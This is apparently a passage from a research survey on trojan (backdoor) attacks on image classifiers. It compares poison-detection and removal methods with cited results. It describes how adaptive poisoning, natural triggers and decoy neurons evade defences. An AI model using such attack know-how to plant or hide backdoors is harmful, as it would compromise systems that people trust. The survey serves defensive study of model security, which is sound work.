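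One way of looking for clusters failed there, but the clusters may still exist. Qi and colleagues found a clear gap between poisoned and clean examples for a source-specific trojan when they trained the network with standard data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. They then designed adaptive attacks to close the gap by poisoning the data, without controlling training.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 150 examples carrying the attacker's label, or about 3% of the target class. The silhouette score here compares the poisoned examples with the clean ones, and the other columns give the share of poisoned examples each defence found, averaged over three runs. SPECTRE is a 2021 method that applies more advanced robust statistics to the activations.

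| Attack | Silhouette score | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.47 | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blend | 0.26 | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Source-specific | 0.29 | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive patch | 0.09 | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive blend | 0.11 | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |

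SPECTRE found at least 96% of the poison in every ordinary attack, so the poisoned examples must have been separable from the clean ones each time. Activation clustering and SCAn still missed all the poison in the blend attack, which wasn't designed to evade them. A defence can therefore fail on separable data, especially when there is little poison.

Every method failed against the adaptive attacks. After cleaning and retraining, the adaptive patch still worked on at least 93% of triggered images and the adaptive blend on at least 62%. The trade-off for the attacker was that the adaptive blend was a weaker trojan, with a success rate of 76.5% before any defence, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary blend.

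These attacks are also limited by the number of poisoned examples. When Qi and colleagues increased it towards 1,000, the defences began to find the examples again, because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger. Even with 150, a boundary drawn by someone who already knew which examples were poisoned showed some difference between the poisoned and clean examples. Attackers who also control the training have removed that difference entirely, but the researchers left open whether an attacker who controls only the data can do so.

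Poison can also overlap with clean data when its labels are correct. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with no visible trigger in the training set. The defence was given the class to check and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found about half.

### Trojans nobody planted

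A network can have a trojan-like weakness even if its training set contains no poison. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 ordinary networks and searched them for patterns that would make the network give many inputs a chosen label. They found 315 of these natural trojans, with at least one in every network. One was a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made an image classifier give the same wrong label to 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed another network's verdict on 90% of the reviews tested.

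The main cause seems to be the dataset. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on networks with different designs. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the networks had learned the same superficial patterns from the same images. However, not every kind of trigger has a natural counterpart. For image warping, the triggers the search found worked only 31.5% of the time on average, compared with 88.3% for patches.

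Activation clustering failed to detect images that carried natural triggers. Tao and colleagues say another defence failed similarly because a natural trigger uses features the network learned for its normal task. An attacker's sticker adds its own feature, which the defence can look for. With a natural trojan, there are also no poisoned examples to delete. A defender who trains a new network on the same clean dataset is likely to get similar weaknesses.

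Natural trojans arguably aren't trojans, since nobody put them there. Someone who wants to know whether an attacker tampered with the data could reasonably call one a false alarm. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants a network that a patch can't fool.

### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can find triggers without making assumptions. Statisticians who remove outliers usually know something about how the clean data is distributed, for example that it follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, a trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature such as a cat's whiskers, because both appear in some of the images and help to predict their label.

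In their example, an attacker pastes hats onto some of the cat photographs in a training set. The labels are correct and cats sometimes wear hats, but the resulting network is more likely to classify another picture as a cat when someone adds a hat to it. The network would have learned the same thing if those photographs had been in the dataset originally. The attacker may not even need to change the data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to other animals can make a network trained on CIFAR-10 classify them as deer.

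A person can of course say that hats should have nothing to do with cats. But this judgement comes from knowing what the labels mean, and the statistics of the dataset don't contain it. The argument therefore rules out a universal automatic detector, while leaving room for methods that work on particular kinds of attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they take for granted:

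- Poisoned and clean examples are separable in the activations. The adaptive attacks break this assumption.
- The trigger has a certain form, such as being small. A hat need not be.
- Poisoned examples don't help the network to classify clean ones. Some clean-label poison does.
- Common features of the clean data are enough for good accuracy, so the defender can ignore any feature that appears in only a few examples. In real datasets, rare features often matter.

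Their answer is to choose an assumption that an attacker can't easily break without weakening his own attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let g(k) be how firmly a network gives examples with a certain feature their training labels, on average, when exactly k other examples in its training set have that feature. The strength is the effect of adding one more:

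s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding a few pictures of a rare dog breed to the training set quickly improves a network's accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weak feature, because adding more pictures that contain it changes little. A trigger must become strong at some level of poisoning, because it has no effect on the network without poison and controls the output once there is enough. Khaddaj and colleagues say that if some natural feature were stronger still, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defence would have no basis for flagging the attacker's first.

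Their method estimates how much each training example affects the network's answer on every other one. It then searches for groups of examples that strongly support each other's labels, deletes the 10% of examples that appear most often in such groups, and trains a new network. The estimates take a lot of computation. For each attack, the researchers trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10.

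They also tested whether the assumption was true. In seven of eight attacks, the estimated strength of the trigger distinguished poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of at least 97%. (AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned example scores above a random clean one, so 50% is chance.) In the other attack, the AUROC was only 60.9%. Each random half of that dataset already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When they used random subsets of 30% instead, the AUROC rose to 99.3%.

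This is a good response to the criticism that every defence rests on hidden assumptions, since the assumption here is explicit and an experiment found a case where it failed. But the experiment used the true list of poisoned examples, which a defender with an unknown dataset doesn't have, so the defender can't run the same check to find out whether 50% or 30% is the right size.

After cleaning and retraining, the networks classified at least 83% of triggered images correctly in all eight attacks, while their accuracy on clean images fell by one to three percentage points. Activation clustering did much worse. In an attack that mislabelled 1.5% of the dataset, the network trained on data cleaned this way classified only 19.7% of triggered images correctly, about the same as with no defence. Tamang had found most of the poison with activation clustering at a similar poisoning rate but with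 a different network, so the method's success in one set-up may not carry over to another.

Inverse self-paced learning, a 2021 method, takes less compute than Khaddaj and colleagues' method and did slightly better against six of the eight attacks. It assumes that poison doesn't help the network classify clean data, but in the other two attacks, the poisoned images were correctly labelled and had only a trigger added, so they were still useful for learning the class. With 10% of the dataset poisoned in this way, inverse self-paced learning left the network with 71.3% accuracy on triggered images, compared with 84.7% for Khaddaj and colleagues' method.

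## Are visible triggers easier to find in the training data?

Papers on trojans often assume that a trigger people can see is easier to catch. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) says that visible triggers are "easily detected by human eyes". *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) calls patches and blends relatively easy to detect because they are easy to see. Both papers state this as background and don't test it.

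Visible triggers might be easier to find for three reasons. A person looking through the data can spot a patch or a wrong label. Averaging the images in a suspicious cluster makes a fixed patch stand out. A network also learns a constant, high-contrast pattern quickly and represents it distinctly, which helps methods such as activation clustering.

Those methods don't directly depend on whether a trigger is visible. When Chen and colleagues clustered images by their raw pixels, they mostly failed to separate the poisoned ones at a 10% poisoning rate, even though the trigger was visible. A visible trigger can therefore make activation clustering work better only if its visibility changes how the network represents the poisoned images.

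### What people notice

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, measured how well people spot different triggers. Their own trigger is a slight warp, which is the same in every poisoned image. To create it, they lay a four-by-four grid of points over the image, shift each point a little in a random direction, and move the pixels in between smoothly to match. They argue that people are good at noticing something that doesn't belong in a picture but bad at noticing small changes of shape.

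Researchers trained 40 people in what to look for and showed them images, half of them altered. The participants caught 91.3% of the images with patches, 97.3% of those with stripes and 98.6% of those with a blended pattern, but only 61.4% of the warped ones. They also wrongly flagged 6.1% of the original images in the patch test and 17.4% in the warping test.

So visible triggers are easier for people to find, but a real training set contains far less poison than this test did. Suppose 150 of 50,000 images have a patch and a reviewer performs as well as these participants. The reviewer would catch 137 of the 150 and wrongly flag about 3,040 clean images. If the 150 images were warped instead, the reviewer would catch 92 and wrongly flag about 8,670 clean ones.

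A reviewer could also check a random sample. If a share p of the dataset is poisoned, the chance that a sample of n images contains at least one poisoned image is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of about 1,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In the face-recognition attack, which had 115 poisoned examples among 600,000, a reviewer would need to sample about 15,600 images for the same chance. Looking at all 600,000 for one second each would take 167 hours.

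A fixed patch helps the defender a lot, because someone who recognises one poisoned image can have a computer search the rest of the dataset for the same pixels.

A wrong label can reveal a poisoned image even if nobody sees the trigger. WaNet's poisoned images all get the target label, so a warped image of a cat might be labelled "plane", and a reviewer could reject it without noticing the warp. But Guo and colleagues point out that checking labels takes manual work or good labelling tools, which may be hard to build.

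### What averaging reveals

Averaging the images in a cluster removes most of what differs between them and keeps what they share. If every image has the same patch in the same place, the average contains an exact copy of it. For a blended pattern v with blend ratio λ, the result is

average of poisoned images = λ · v + (1 − λ) · average of the original images

Averaging the poisoned images blurs the objects together but keeps a constant trigger at full strength, so it can expose a trigger that nobody would notice in a single image. For example, suppose an attacker brightens the same pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 1,000 images. If that pixel's original brightness has a standard deviation of about 0.25, its average over those images will have a random error of only about 0.008, so the change should stand out clearly from the neighbouring pixels.

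Warping, by contrast, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original, using the same weights for every image. The average of the warped images is therefore a warped version of the average image, which is a blur with slightly different contours. A trigger that changes from image to image also tends to average out.

This step works best when the defender already has a cluster that is mostly poison, so it is better for confirming a suspicion than for finding the poison. The average image can also reveal that the images are mislabeled without showing the trigger. In the poisoned "zero" class that Chen and colleagues examined, the average image of the suspicious cluster looked like a nine.

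### Does the network learn visible triggers faster?

The best evidence comes from a benchmark in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022). It covers 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs and nine of them on GTSRB, a set of about 39,000 traffic-sign images in 43 classes. One defence it tests is anti-backdoor learning, which looks for examples that the network learns unusually fast.

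On CIFAR-10, anti-backdoor learning reduced the success rate of an ordinary patch to 7.7% and that of a blended pattern to 6.9%. It did almost nothing against two triggers that differ from image to image, leaving success rates of 95.8% for Dynamic and 99.6% for ISSBA, which is also invisible. The benchmark classes the blended pattern and ISSBA, but not Dynamic, among attacks with less obvious triggers.

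The results fit better with the network quickly learning a pattern that stays the same than with visibility making a trigger easier to find. If visibility were the cause, anti-backdoor learning should have worked better against Dynamic than against the blend, but it did not. Visible patches are usually constant too, so it is easy to credit visibility for the effect.

### The same methods on different triggers

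The benchmark also included several methods that look for groups in the activations. The table gives the share of poisoned images that two of them found, averaged over three runs. The optimised patch is a pattern calculated to be easy for the network to learn. The two attacks marked "correct labels" are clean-label attacks.

| Trigger | Poisoned photographs (estimate) | Activation clustering, photographs | SCAn, photographs | Activation clustering, signs |
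|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 150 | 100% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Optimised patch | 150 | 0% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Blend | 150 | 65.6% | 93.1% | 95.6% |
| Dynamic | 150 | 0% | 96.0% | 86.6% |
| Label-consistent (correct labels) | 150 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| Stripes (correct labels) | 1,000 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 80.2% |
| ISSBA | 1,000 | 93.1% | 92.4% | not tested |
| Warping (WaNet) | at least 1,600 | 94.8% | 87.7% | 0% |

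The estimates come from spectral signatures, another method in the benchmark, which deletes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images from every class. For the patch, it deleted 4.2% of the clean photographs, which is consistent with 150 poisoned images if the assumed number was correct. It deleted about 29% for stripes and ISSBA and 48% for warping, so those attacks must have used much more poison. Each attack in the benchmark used the lowest poisoning rate at which it still worked well.

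The zero for the optimised patch is doubtful, because the same paper reports that this trigger worked on only 1.7% of images after activation clustering and retraining. That would be very unlikely if the method had left all the poisoned data in place.

Even without that result, visibility doesn't predict the results in the photographs column well. Activation clustering found over 90% of the poisoned images for warping and ISSBA, but none for Dynamic. The number of poisoned images explains the results better. When there were 1,000 or more, the method found at least 93% of them, whatever the trigger looked like. When there were 150, it found anywhere from none to all of them.

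The patch and blend attacks poisoned about the same number of photographs, and both used wrong labels. Activation clustering found all the patches but an average of only 65.6% of the blends, which would fit two nearly perfect runs and one complete failure. The people in Nguyen and Tran's test, however, caught slightly more blends than patches. The blends in the two papers may have differed in strength, so the comparison isn't strict, but it doesn't support the idea that the method and people struggle with the same triggers.

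The results of a detector that examines the images without using the trained network didn't match what people can see either. On the photographs, it found all the patches and only 6.1% of the warped images, as expected. But it also found 80.3% of the ISSBA images and only 41.0% of the striped ones, although people can see stripes easily.

The traffic signs partly reverse the pattern. Activation clustering found nearly all the patched signs and none of the warped ones, though SCAn found 93.1% of those. Activation clustering may have missed the warped signs for a reason other than the warp, because it usually treats the smaller cluster as poison. An average class makes up only 2.3% of this dataset, so if the poisoning rate was similar to the one for the photographs (at least 3%), poison would outnumber clean signs in a class of average size.

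Nguyen and Tran ran no dataset-level defence because they considered such defences inapplicable to their attack, in which the supplier controls the training and delivers a finished network. They also used that control to train the network on correctly labelled images with other random warps, which forced it to learn one particular warp.

Results for the same method and datasets can also differ between papers. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) reports that activation clustering was promising on CIFAR-10 but failed in most cases on GTSRB. In the benchmark, activation clustering found at least 80% of the poison in six of nine attacks on GTSRB but in only four of 11 on CIFAR-10. One paper's results for a visible trigger are therefore weak evidence about visible triggers in general.

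Whether a trigger is visible may matter less with a better detector. The benchmark's own method, confusion training, is meant to stop a network from fitting clean examples while still letting it fit the poisoned ones. It found at least 94% of the poisoned examples for every trigger on both datasets.

### Making one trigger fainter

The survey *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) contains an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of visibility. The attacker took 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, brightened the same single pixel in each, and labelled them as birds. Only the amount of brightening varied between versions. According to the survey, an increase of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 was not visible.

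The table gives the share of poison found by activation clustering and by cluster impurity, another dataset-level defence.

| Change to the pixel | Activation clustering | Cluster impurity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 62.2% | 96.2% |
| 0.20 | 69.1% | 98.0% |
| 0.25 | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| 0.30 | 74.1% | 97.6% |
| 0.35 | 85.1% | 98.9% |
| 0.40 | 84.7% | 98.5% |

This experiment is the best support for the claim that visible triggers are easier to find, because a stronger change made the poison easier for activation clustering to separate while the labels, the target class and the number of poisoned images stayed fixed. The experimenters also made the method's task easier by specifying which class was poisoned and always picking the right cluster. Even so, at a change of 0.40 the method discarded 1,800 of the 5,000 clean bird photographs. In a plot of the activations, the poisoned images were grouped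 together but surrounded by clean ones.

The strength of the trigger made little difference to cluster impurity, so much of the apparent advantage of a stronger trigger came from the weakness of another detector. Cluster impurity allows more than two clusters per class and uses all the activations without compressing them. It then blurs the images slightly and checks whether the network's answers change. Blurring weakens the altered pixel, so the network tends to recognise the plane again.

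The experiment also did not test which versions people could see. The attack success rate varied with trigger strength, so the stronger versions may have been easier to detect because the network had learned them better.

Other faint triggers were harder to find. In *Check Your Other Door!* (2021), the attacker hides the trigger in an image's frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns of light and dark that make it up. When 0.4% of the training data was poisoned, spectral signatures found 6%, 45% and 33% of the poisoned images in three networks. In the network with the clearest activation clustering result, that method found no two distant clusters. Hidden-trigger attacks, which show the patch only after training, also defeated spectral signatures for most pairs of classes. Neither experiment included a visible trigger at the same poisoning rate.

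A defender can respond to such triggers by searching for the pattern itself. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) jointly estimates the trigger, the target class and the poisoned images. Removing the flagged images reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 to 4.9% or less.

### Everyday objects

Some triggers are easy to see but don't look suspicious to a reviewer. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without objects such as sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. They trained face-recognition networks to identify anyone with the chosen object as one particular person. A reviewer would see the sunglasses in a training photo but might find only the incorrect name label suspicious.

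When a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned, activation clustering found 41% to 54% of the poisoned photographs, depending on the object, and spectral signatures found 41% to 45%. Activation clustering also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photographs, so it was more likely to flag clean photographs than poisoned ones.

Wenger and colleagues' explanation is that a network already trained on faces may have features for sunglasses and scarves, so these triggers would activate many of the same neurons as clean photographs. They measured correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between the activations for clean photographs and for photographs with a trigger. But sunglasses had the lowest correlation, and activation clustering still found only 47% of the photographs with them.

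Another possible explanation is the amount of poison. The training set had about 428 clean photographs, or 43 per person. To poison a quarter of the total, the attacker has to add about 143 photographs, all labeled with the same person's name. Roughly 77% of that class would then be poison. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume that poison is a minority of a class, so they might have failed here with an ordinary digital patch too. The experiment didn't include such a patch for comparison, so we can't tell the two explanations apart.

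Everyday objects have a different disadvantage for the attacker, since people may set off the trojan by accident. More than half of 26 other accessories activated the bandana trojan over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that activated it most often. The network's owner might notice these errors in ordinary testing.

### Visibility and what comes with it

The table below sorts the main cases by whether people can easily see the trigger and whether activation clustering found at least 80% of the poison, the benchmark's standard for success.

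| | Found at least 80% | Found less than 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | Patch: 100% of photographs, 97.0% of signs; stripes: 99.5% and 80.2% | Dynamic: 0% of photographs; everyday objects: 41–54% |
| Hard to see | Warping: 94.8% of photographs; ISSBA: 93.1% | Warping: 0% of signs; single pixel, changed by 0.25 or less: 62–76% |

All four combinations occur. Some methods can still separate poison listed in the right-hand column, as SCAn did when it found 96.0% of the Dynamic images. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* found a similar mismatch using measurements that don't depend on a particular defence. Patches and blends changed the image by a small to moderate amount but left a clear separation in the activations. Clean-label attacks tended to change the image more and leave a weaker separation.

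Visible triggers may have a reputation for being easy to find partly because of the experiments that made them famous. The stop-sign attack used a visible sticker, but it also used wrong labels, a single target class and many poisoned examples.

Wrong labels help both a reviewer and activation clustering find poison, but poison with correct labels can still be detected from the network's activations. In the benchmark, SCAn found at least 98% of the poisoned photographs in both attacks that used correct labels. Guo and colleagues describe a defence against another kind of clean-label poison, in which an image looks like one class but has activations like another's. The defence compares each image's label with the labels of the images whose activations are most similar, and it found all the poison in a CIFAR-10 test.

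Activation clustering seems to depend less on there being a single target class, since it worked on the handwritten digits even though every class contained poison. A source-specific trigger, even a visible one, can weaken the separation between poisoned and clean examples.

More poison can make detection easier or harder, because too little may not form a clear group and too much is no longer a minority. At the poisoning rate where activation clustering missed all of Tamang's plain white squares, spectral signatures also failed, and he has no explanation for the second failure.

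On this evidence, a trigger's visibility predicts well whether a person will notice a poisoned image, but only weakly whether a dataset-level method will find it. The single-pixel experiment suggests that higher contrast can help the method, but how consistent the trigger is across images and the amount of poison often seem to matter more.

A controlled comparison would use one pattern at several blend ratios, with the same network, source images, labels, target class and number of poisoned images. To measure each version's visibility, people who don't know the trigger would judge a mix of poisoned and clean images. The experimenters would compare only versions with nearly equal attack success rates, and run several detection methods on each. They would then repeat the test with a pattern that changes from image to image, to separate the effect of visibility from the effect of using the same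 pattern every time.

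## How do removal methods take a trojan out of a trained network?

A defender who has only the trained network can't delete poisoned examples, so she has to change the network itself. Blind removal methods need only some clean data, and a defender can use them without knowing whether the network has a trojan. Guided methods first reconstruct the trigger, or something with the same effect, and then train the network to ignore it. Tests on CIFAR-10 often give the defender 500 to 2,500 clean images, or 1% to 5% of the training set.

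### Fine-tuning

The simplest blind method is fine-tuning, which continues training the network on clean, correctly labelled examples, usually in smaller steps than the original training. This is meant to gradually remove the trojan, since none of the new examples contain its trigger.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried this on trojaned networks for recognising faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for faces, but only from 77.0% to 43.5% for digits and from 99.1% to 92.1% for signs. (The sign attack aimed for any wrong label, so its success rate is the share of the network's normal accuracy that the trigger destroys.)

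The researchers' explanation depends on how a neuron computes its output. In these networks, a neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights w, adds a constant b called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero:

output = max(0, w · inputs + b)

If a neuron's weighted inputs plus its bias come to well below zero for every clean example, the neuron outputs zero, and a small change to its weights or bias doesn't affect the network's answers. Training therefore leaves them unchanged, along with the neuron's connections to the next layer, which only multiply that zero. As a result, fine-tuning can leave a neuron intact if it responds only to the trigger.

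In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) say fine-tuning can also fail because a well-trained network already has a low loss on clean data, so fine-tuning barely changes its weights. They say it is unreliable when the clean data is less than 10% of the size of the original training set.

Fine-tuning with larger training steps removes more of the trojan but also lowers accuracy on clean data more. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned networks with six different trojans on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Doubling the step size increased the average reduction in attack success from 85.2 to 94.6 percentage points, but it also doubled the average loss of clean accuracy from 3.5 to 7.0 points.

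### Pruning quiet neurons

If the trojan uses neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs, the defender can delete those neurons before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues call this combination fine-pruning:

1. Run clean examples through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete neurons in order, starting with the lowest average.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean examples has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%.
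4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean examples.

A toy example shows when this works. Suppose the last layer of a traffic-sign network has four neurons, and the network chooses whichever label has the higher score:

stop score = A

speed-limit score = B + C + D

The table gives invented activations for two versions of this network, one where the trojan has its own neuron and one where it shares a neuron with the clean task. Both versions have the same activations on clean signs.

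| Neuron | Clean stop sign | Clean speed-limit sign | Average on clean signs | Stop sign with sticker, own neuron | Stop sign with sticker, shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In both versions, a stop sign with a sticker gets a stop score of 4 and a speed-limit score of 6, so the trojan works. A defender with only clean signs can't tell the versions apart and would delete C and D from each. When the trojan has its own neuron, deleting C and D lowers the stickered sign's speed-limit score from 6 to 0, and the network reads it as a stop sign.

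When the trojan shares a neuron, deleting C and D changes nothing, because the sticker works by making B more active than usual. Deleting B would stop the trojan, but the network would then give a clean speed-limit sign a score of zero for both labels.

Fine-tuning can't change D, which is always zero on clean signs, but it can change B, which is active on speed-limit signs. This is the argument for combining fine-tuning with pruning. But the clean signs don't show how B responds to a sticker, so fine-tuning might change B without stopping the trojan.

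Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the trojan use the same neurons as the network's normal task. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes the least active neurons, trains the smaller network on poisoned data, and puts the deleted neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes the network removes the decoys first. For the face recognition network, pruning alone stopped the trojan only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

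Fine-pruning did much better, reducing this attack's success rate to 0% for faces and digits and 36.6% for signs. For trojans without decoys, it left success rates of 0% for faces, 2.0% for digits and 28.8% for signs, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points.

Fine-pruning can fail when the layer it prunes is small. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Neural Attention Distillation* on a network with few neurons in the last convolutional layer. Six attacks succeeded 67.0% of the time on average after fine-pruning, compared with 37.4% after fine-tuning alone. They suspect that many of the same neurons were involved in both the trojan and the clean task. Liu and colleagues also say they can't rule out that an attacker could choose weights so that fine-tuning produces a network that performs well on clean inputs but still has the trojan.

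### Pruning fragile neurons

Wu and Wang delete neurons that are easy to disturb, whether or not they are quiet. They multiplied the weights and bias of each neuron by numbers close to 1, choosing the numbers that caused the most errors on clean images. Networks with trojans made more errors than a clean network under the same amount of disturbance. Most of the errors from the networks with trojans gave the target label, though none of the images had a trigger. Their explanation is that increasing a neuron's weights and bias can activate it on inputs that would normally leave it silent.

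Their method, adversarial neuron pruning, gives every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which scales its weights. It then looks for the masks that minimise

α · (loss on clean images) + (1 − α) · (highest loss that disturbing the neurons can cause)

The first part protects clean accuracy, and the second lowers the masks of neurons that are dangerous when disturbed. In the main experiments, α was 0.2 and the disturbance could change weights and biases by up to 40%. The method deletes every neuron whose final mask value is below 0.2 and does no fine-tuning.

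The method needs little data because it has few values to learn. The network in these tests had 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. With 500 clean images, the method reduced attack success to below 1% for five of six trojans and to 4.0% for the other, and it lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.5 points.

The method works well only when the disturbance is about the right strength. If the disturbance is too strong, ordinary neurons look fragile too. In one test with a 40% limit on the disturbance, the trojan worked on 0.5% of triggered images when the method calculated the disturbance in one step, but on 31.3% when it took ten steps and found a more harmful one. With a 10% limit, the one-step disturbance was too weak and the trojan still worked on 65.2% of triggered images, while taking ten steps reduced this to 0.9%.

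A defender can't measure attack success without the trigger, so she can't try several settings and keep the best. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings by testing them on a known attack. They found that settings chosen this way also worked on a different trojan.

### Learning from a fine-tuned copy

Neural attention distillation, introduced by Li and colleagues, first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on clean images. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original network is the student. The student then trains on the same images to give the right labels and to match the teacher's attention maps.

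An attention map shows where in the image a layer responds most strongly. For each position, the method squares the activations of all the layer's feature detectors and adds them up. It scales each map to the same overall size and then minimises

classification loss + β · (sum over layers of the distance between the teacher's map and the student's)

Fine-tuning has weakened the trojan in the teacher, so copying the teacher's attention should make the student pay less attention to the trigger. The method used 5% of the clean training data and reduced average attack success across six trojans from 99.0% to 7.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%.

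It is less clear why the student should end up cleaner than its teacher. All the training images are clean, so the attention maps never show how either network responds to the trigger.

The researchers also used a different value of β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. Zeng and colleagues found that the method's success depended heavily on the type of attack and on the random alterations made to the clean images during training. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, say that the trojan often still partly works and that accuracy suffers. They report better results with their version, which also makes the student match how the teacher's attention maps relate to one another.

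### Forgetting the task and relearning it

SEAM, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, makes the network forget nearly everything and then restores only the main task. It first trains the network on clean images with random wrong labels, which change on every pass, until accuracy is very low (below 20% for a task with ten classes). It then trains the network on clean images with the right labels.

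Random labels cause a large loss, which changes the weights much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Most of the change is in layers near the output. The earlier layers can still detect shapes and textures, so the network relearns the main task quickly. It shouldn't relearn the trojan, because none of the new images contain the trigger.

Zhu and colleagues support this with a mathematical analysis that approximates the network as a linear function of its weights. Under that approximation, no other labelling of the same clean images would cause more forgetting of an unknown trojan.

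On handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, SEAM used 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for recovery. On networks from TrojAI, 0.1% was enough for recovery. In a comparison where each method used only 0.1% of the training data, the gap between clean accuracy and attack success was about 90 percentage points after SEAM, compared with roughly 50 to 70 after fine-pruning, attention distillation and a trigger-reconstruction method.

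SEAM requires clean data that resembles the inputs the network will receive in use. Restoring a US traffic-sign network with Swedish signs, for instance, would teach it a different task. Recovery might also bring back any natural trojans.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* resets only the link between the last hidden layer and the labels. The method, ETF-FT, is based on a pattern called neural collapse. Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, describe how the final layer's weights settle into a symmetric arrangement when training continues until the loss is zero. Each class has its own direction, and the directions are as far apart as possible. According to the definition in *Understanding Prompt Tuning for V-L Models Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023), they all have the same length and the same angle between any two of them. For K classes, that angle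 satisfies

cos(angle) = −1 / (K − 1)

The directions are 120 degrees apart with three classes and about 96 degrees apart with ten. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or ETF.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that a trojan weakens the symmetry of neural collapse because it makes the network treat one label differently from the others. The paper's removal method, ETF-FT, replaces the final layer with a randomly generated equiangular tight frame (ETF), keeps it fixed, and fine-tunes the rest of the network on 5% of the clean data. This removes the trojan's path to the target label, and the network has to relearn from clean examples how its features connect to the labels.

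The paper doesn't establish how much the choice of random ETF matters, and it offers no theory of why trojans disturb neural collapse. In one of its comparisons, the method did no better than FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that searches for weights where small changes don't increase the loss much.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Guided methods try to show the network a trigger during training, which clean data alone can't do. The best-known is Neural Cleanse, from 2019, which uses trigger inversion to look for a small patch that works as a trigger. Let x be a clean image, t a pattern, and m a mask that marks where the pattern replaces the image. For a possible target label y, the method adjusts m and t to minimise

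average loss(network((1 − m) · x + m · t), y) + λ · |m|

The first part is small when the network gives images with the patch the label y. In the second, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises size. If a patch of 16 pixels and a patch of 400 both make the network label nearly every image "speed limit", the penalty favours the smaller one.

The defender repeats the search for every label. Without a trojan, getting the network to classify all kinds of signs as speed-limit signs should require a large change to the image. With a sticker trigger, a small change is enough, so the target label should have an unusually small mask.

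In a step called unlearning, the defender then pastes the reconstructed patch onto clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the network on them. Chen and colleagues' relabelling repair worked in much the same way but used real poisoned examples, whereas unlearning needs only clean images and the network. In the toy example, the patch would activate D or raise B to 6, so training could correct whichever neuron the trojan used.

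Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the networks grew larger, though it needs a lot of computation. But unlearning can only be as good as the reconstruction, and Neural Cleanse makes several assumptions about the trigger:

- The trigger is a small, fixed pattern. A colour filter or a warp changes pixels all over the image, so a small mask can't represent it.
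- Only a few labels are targets, so that they stand out from the rest.
- The trigger works on images from many classes. A source-specific trigger doesn't, and Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which one defeated every existing detector except a method that already had triggered images.

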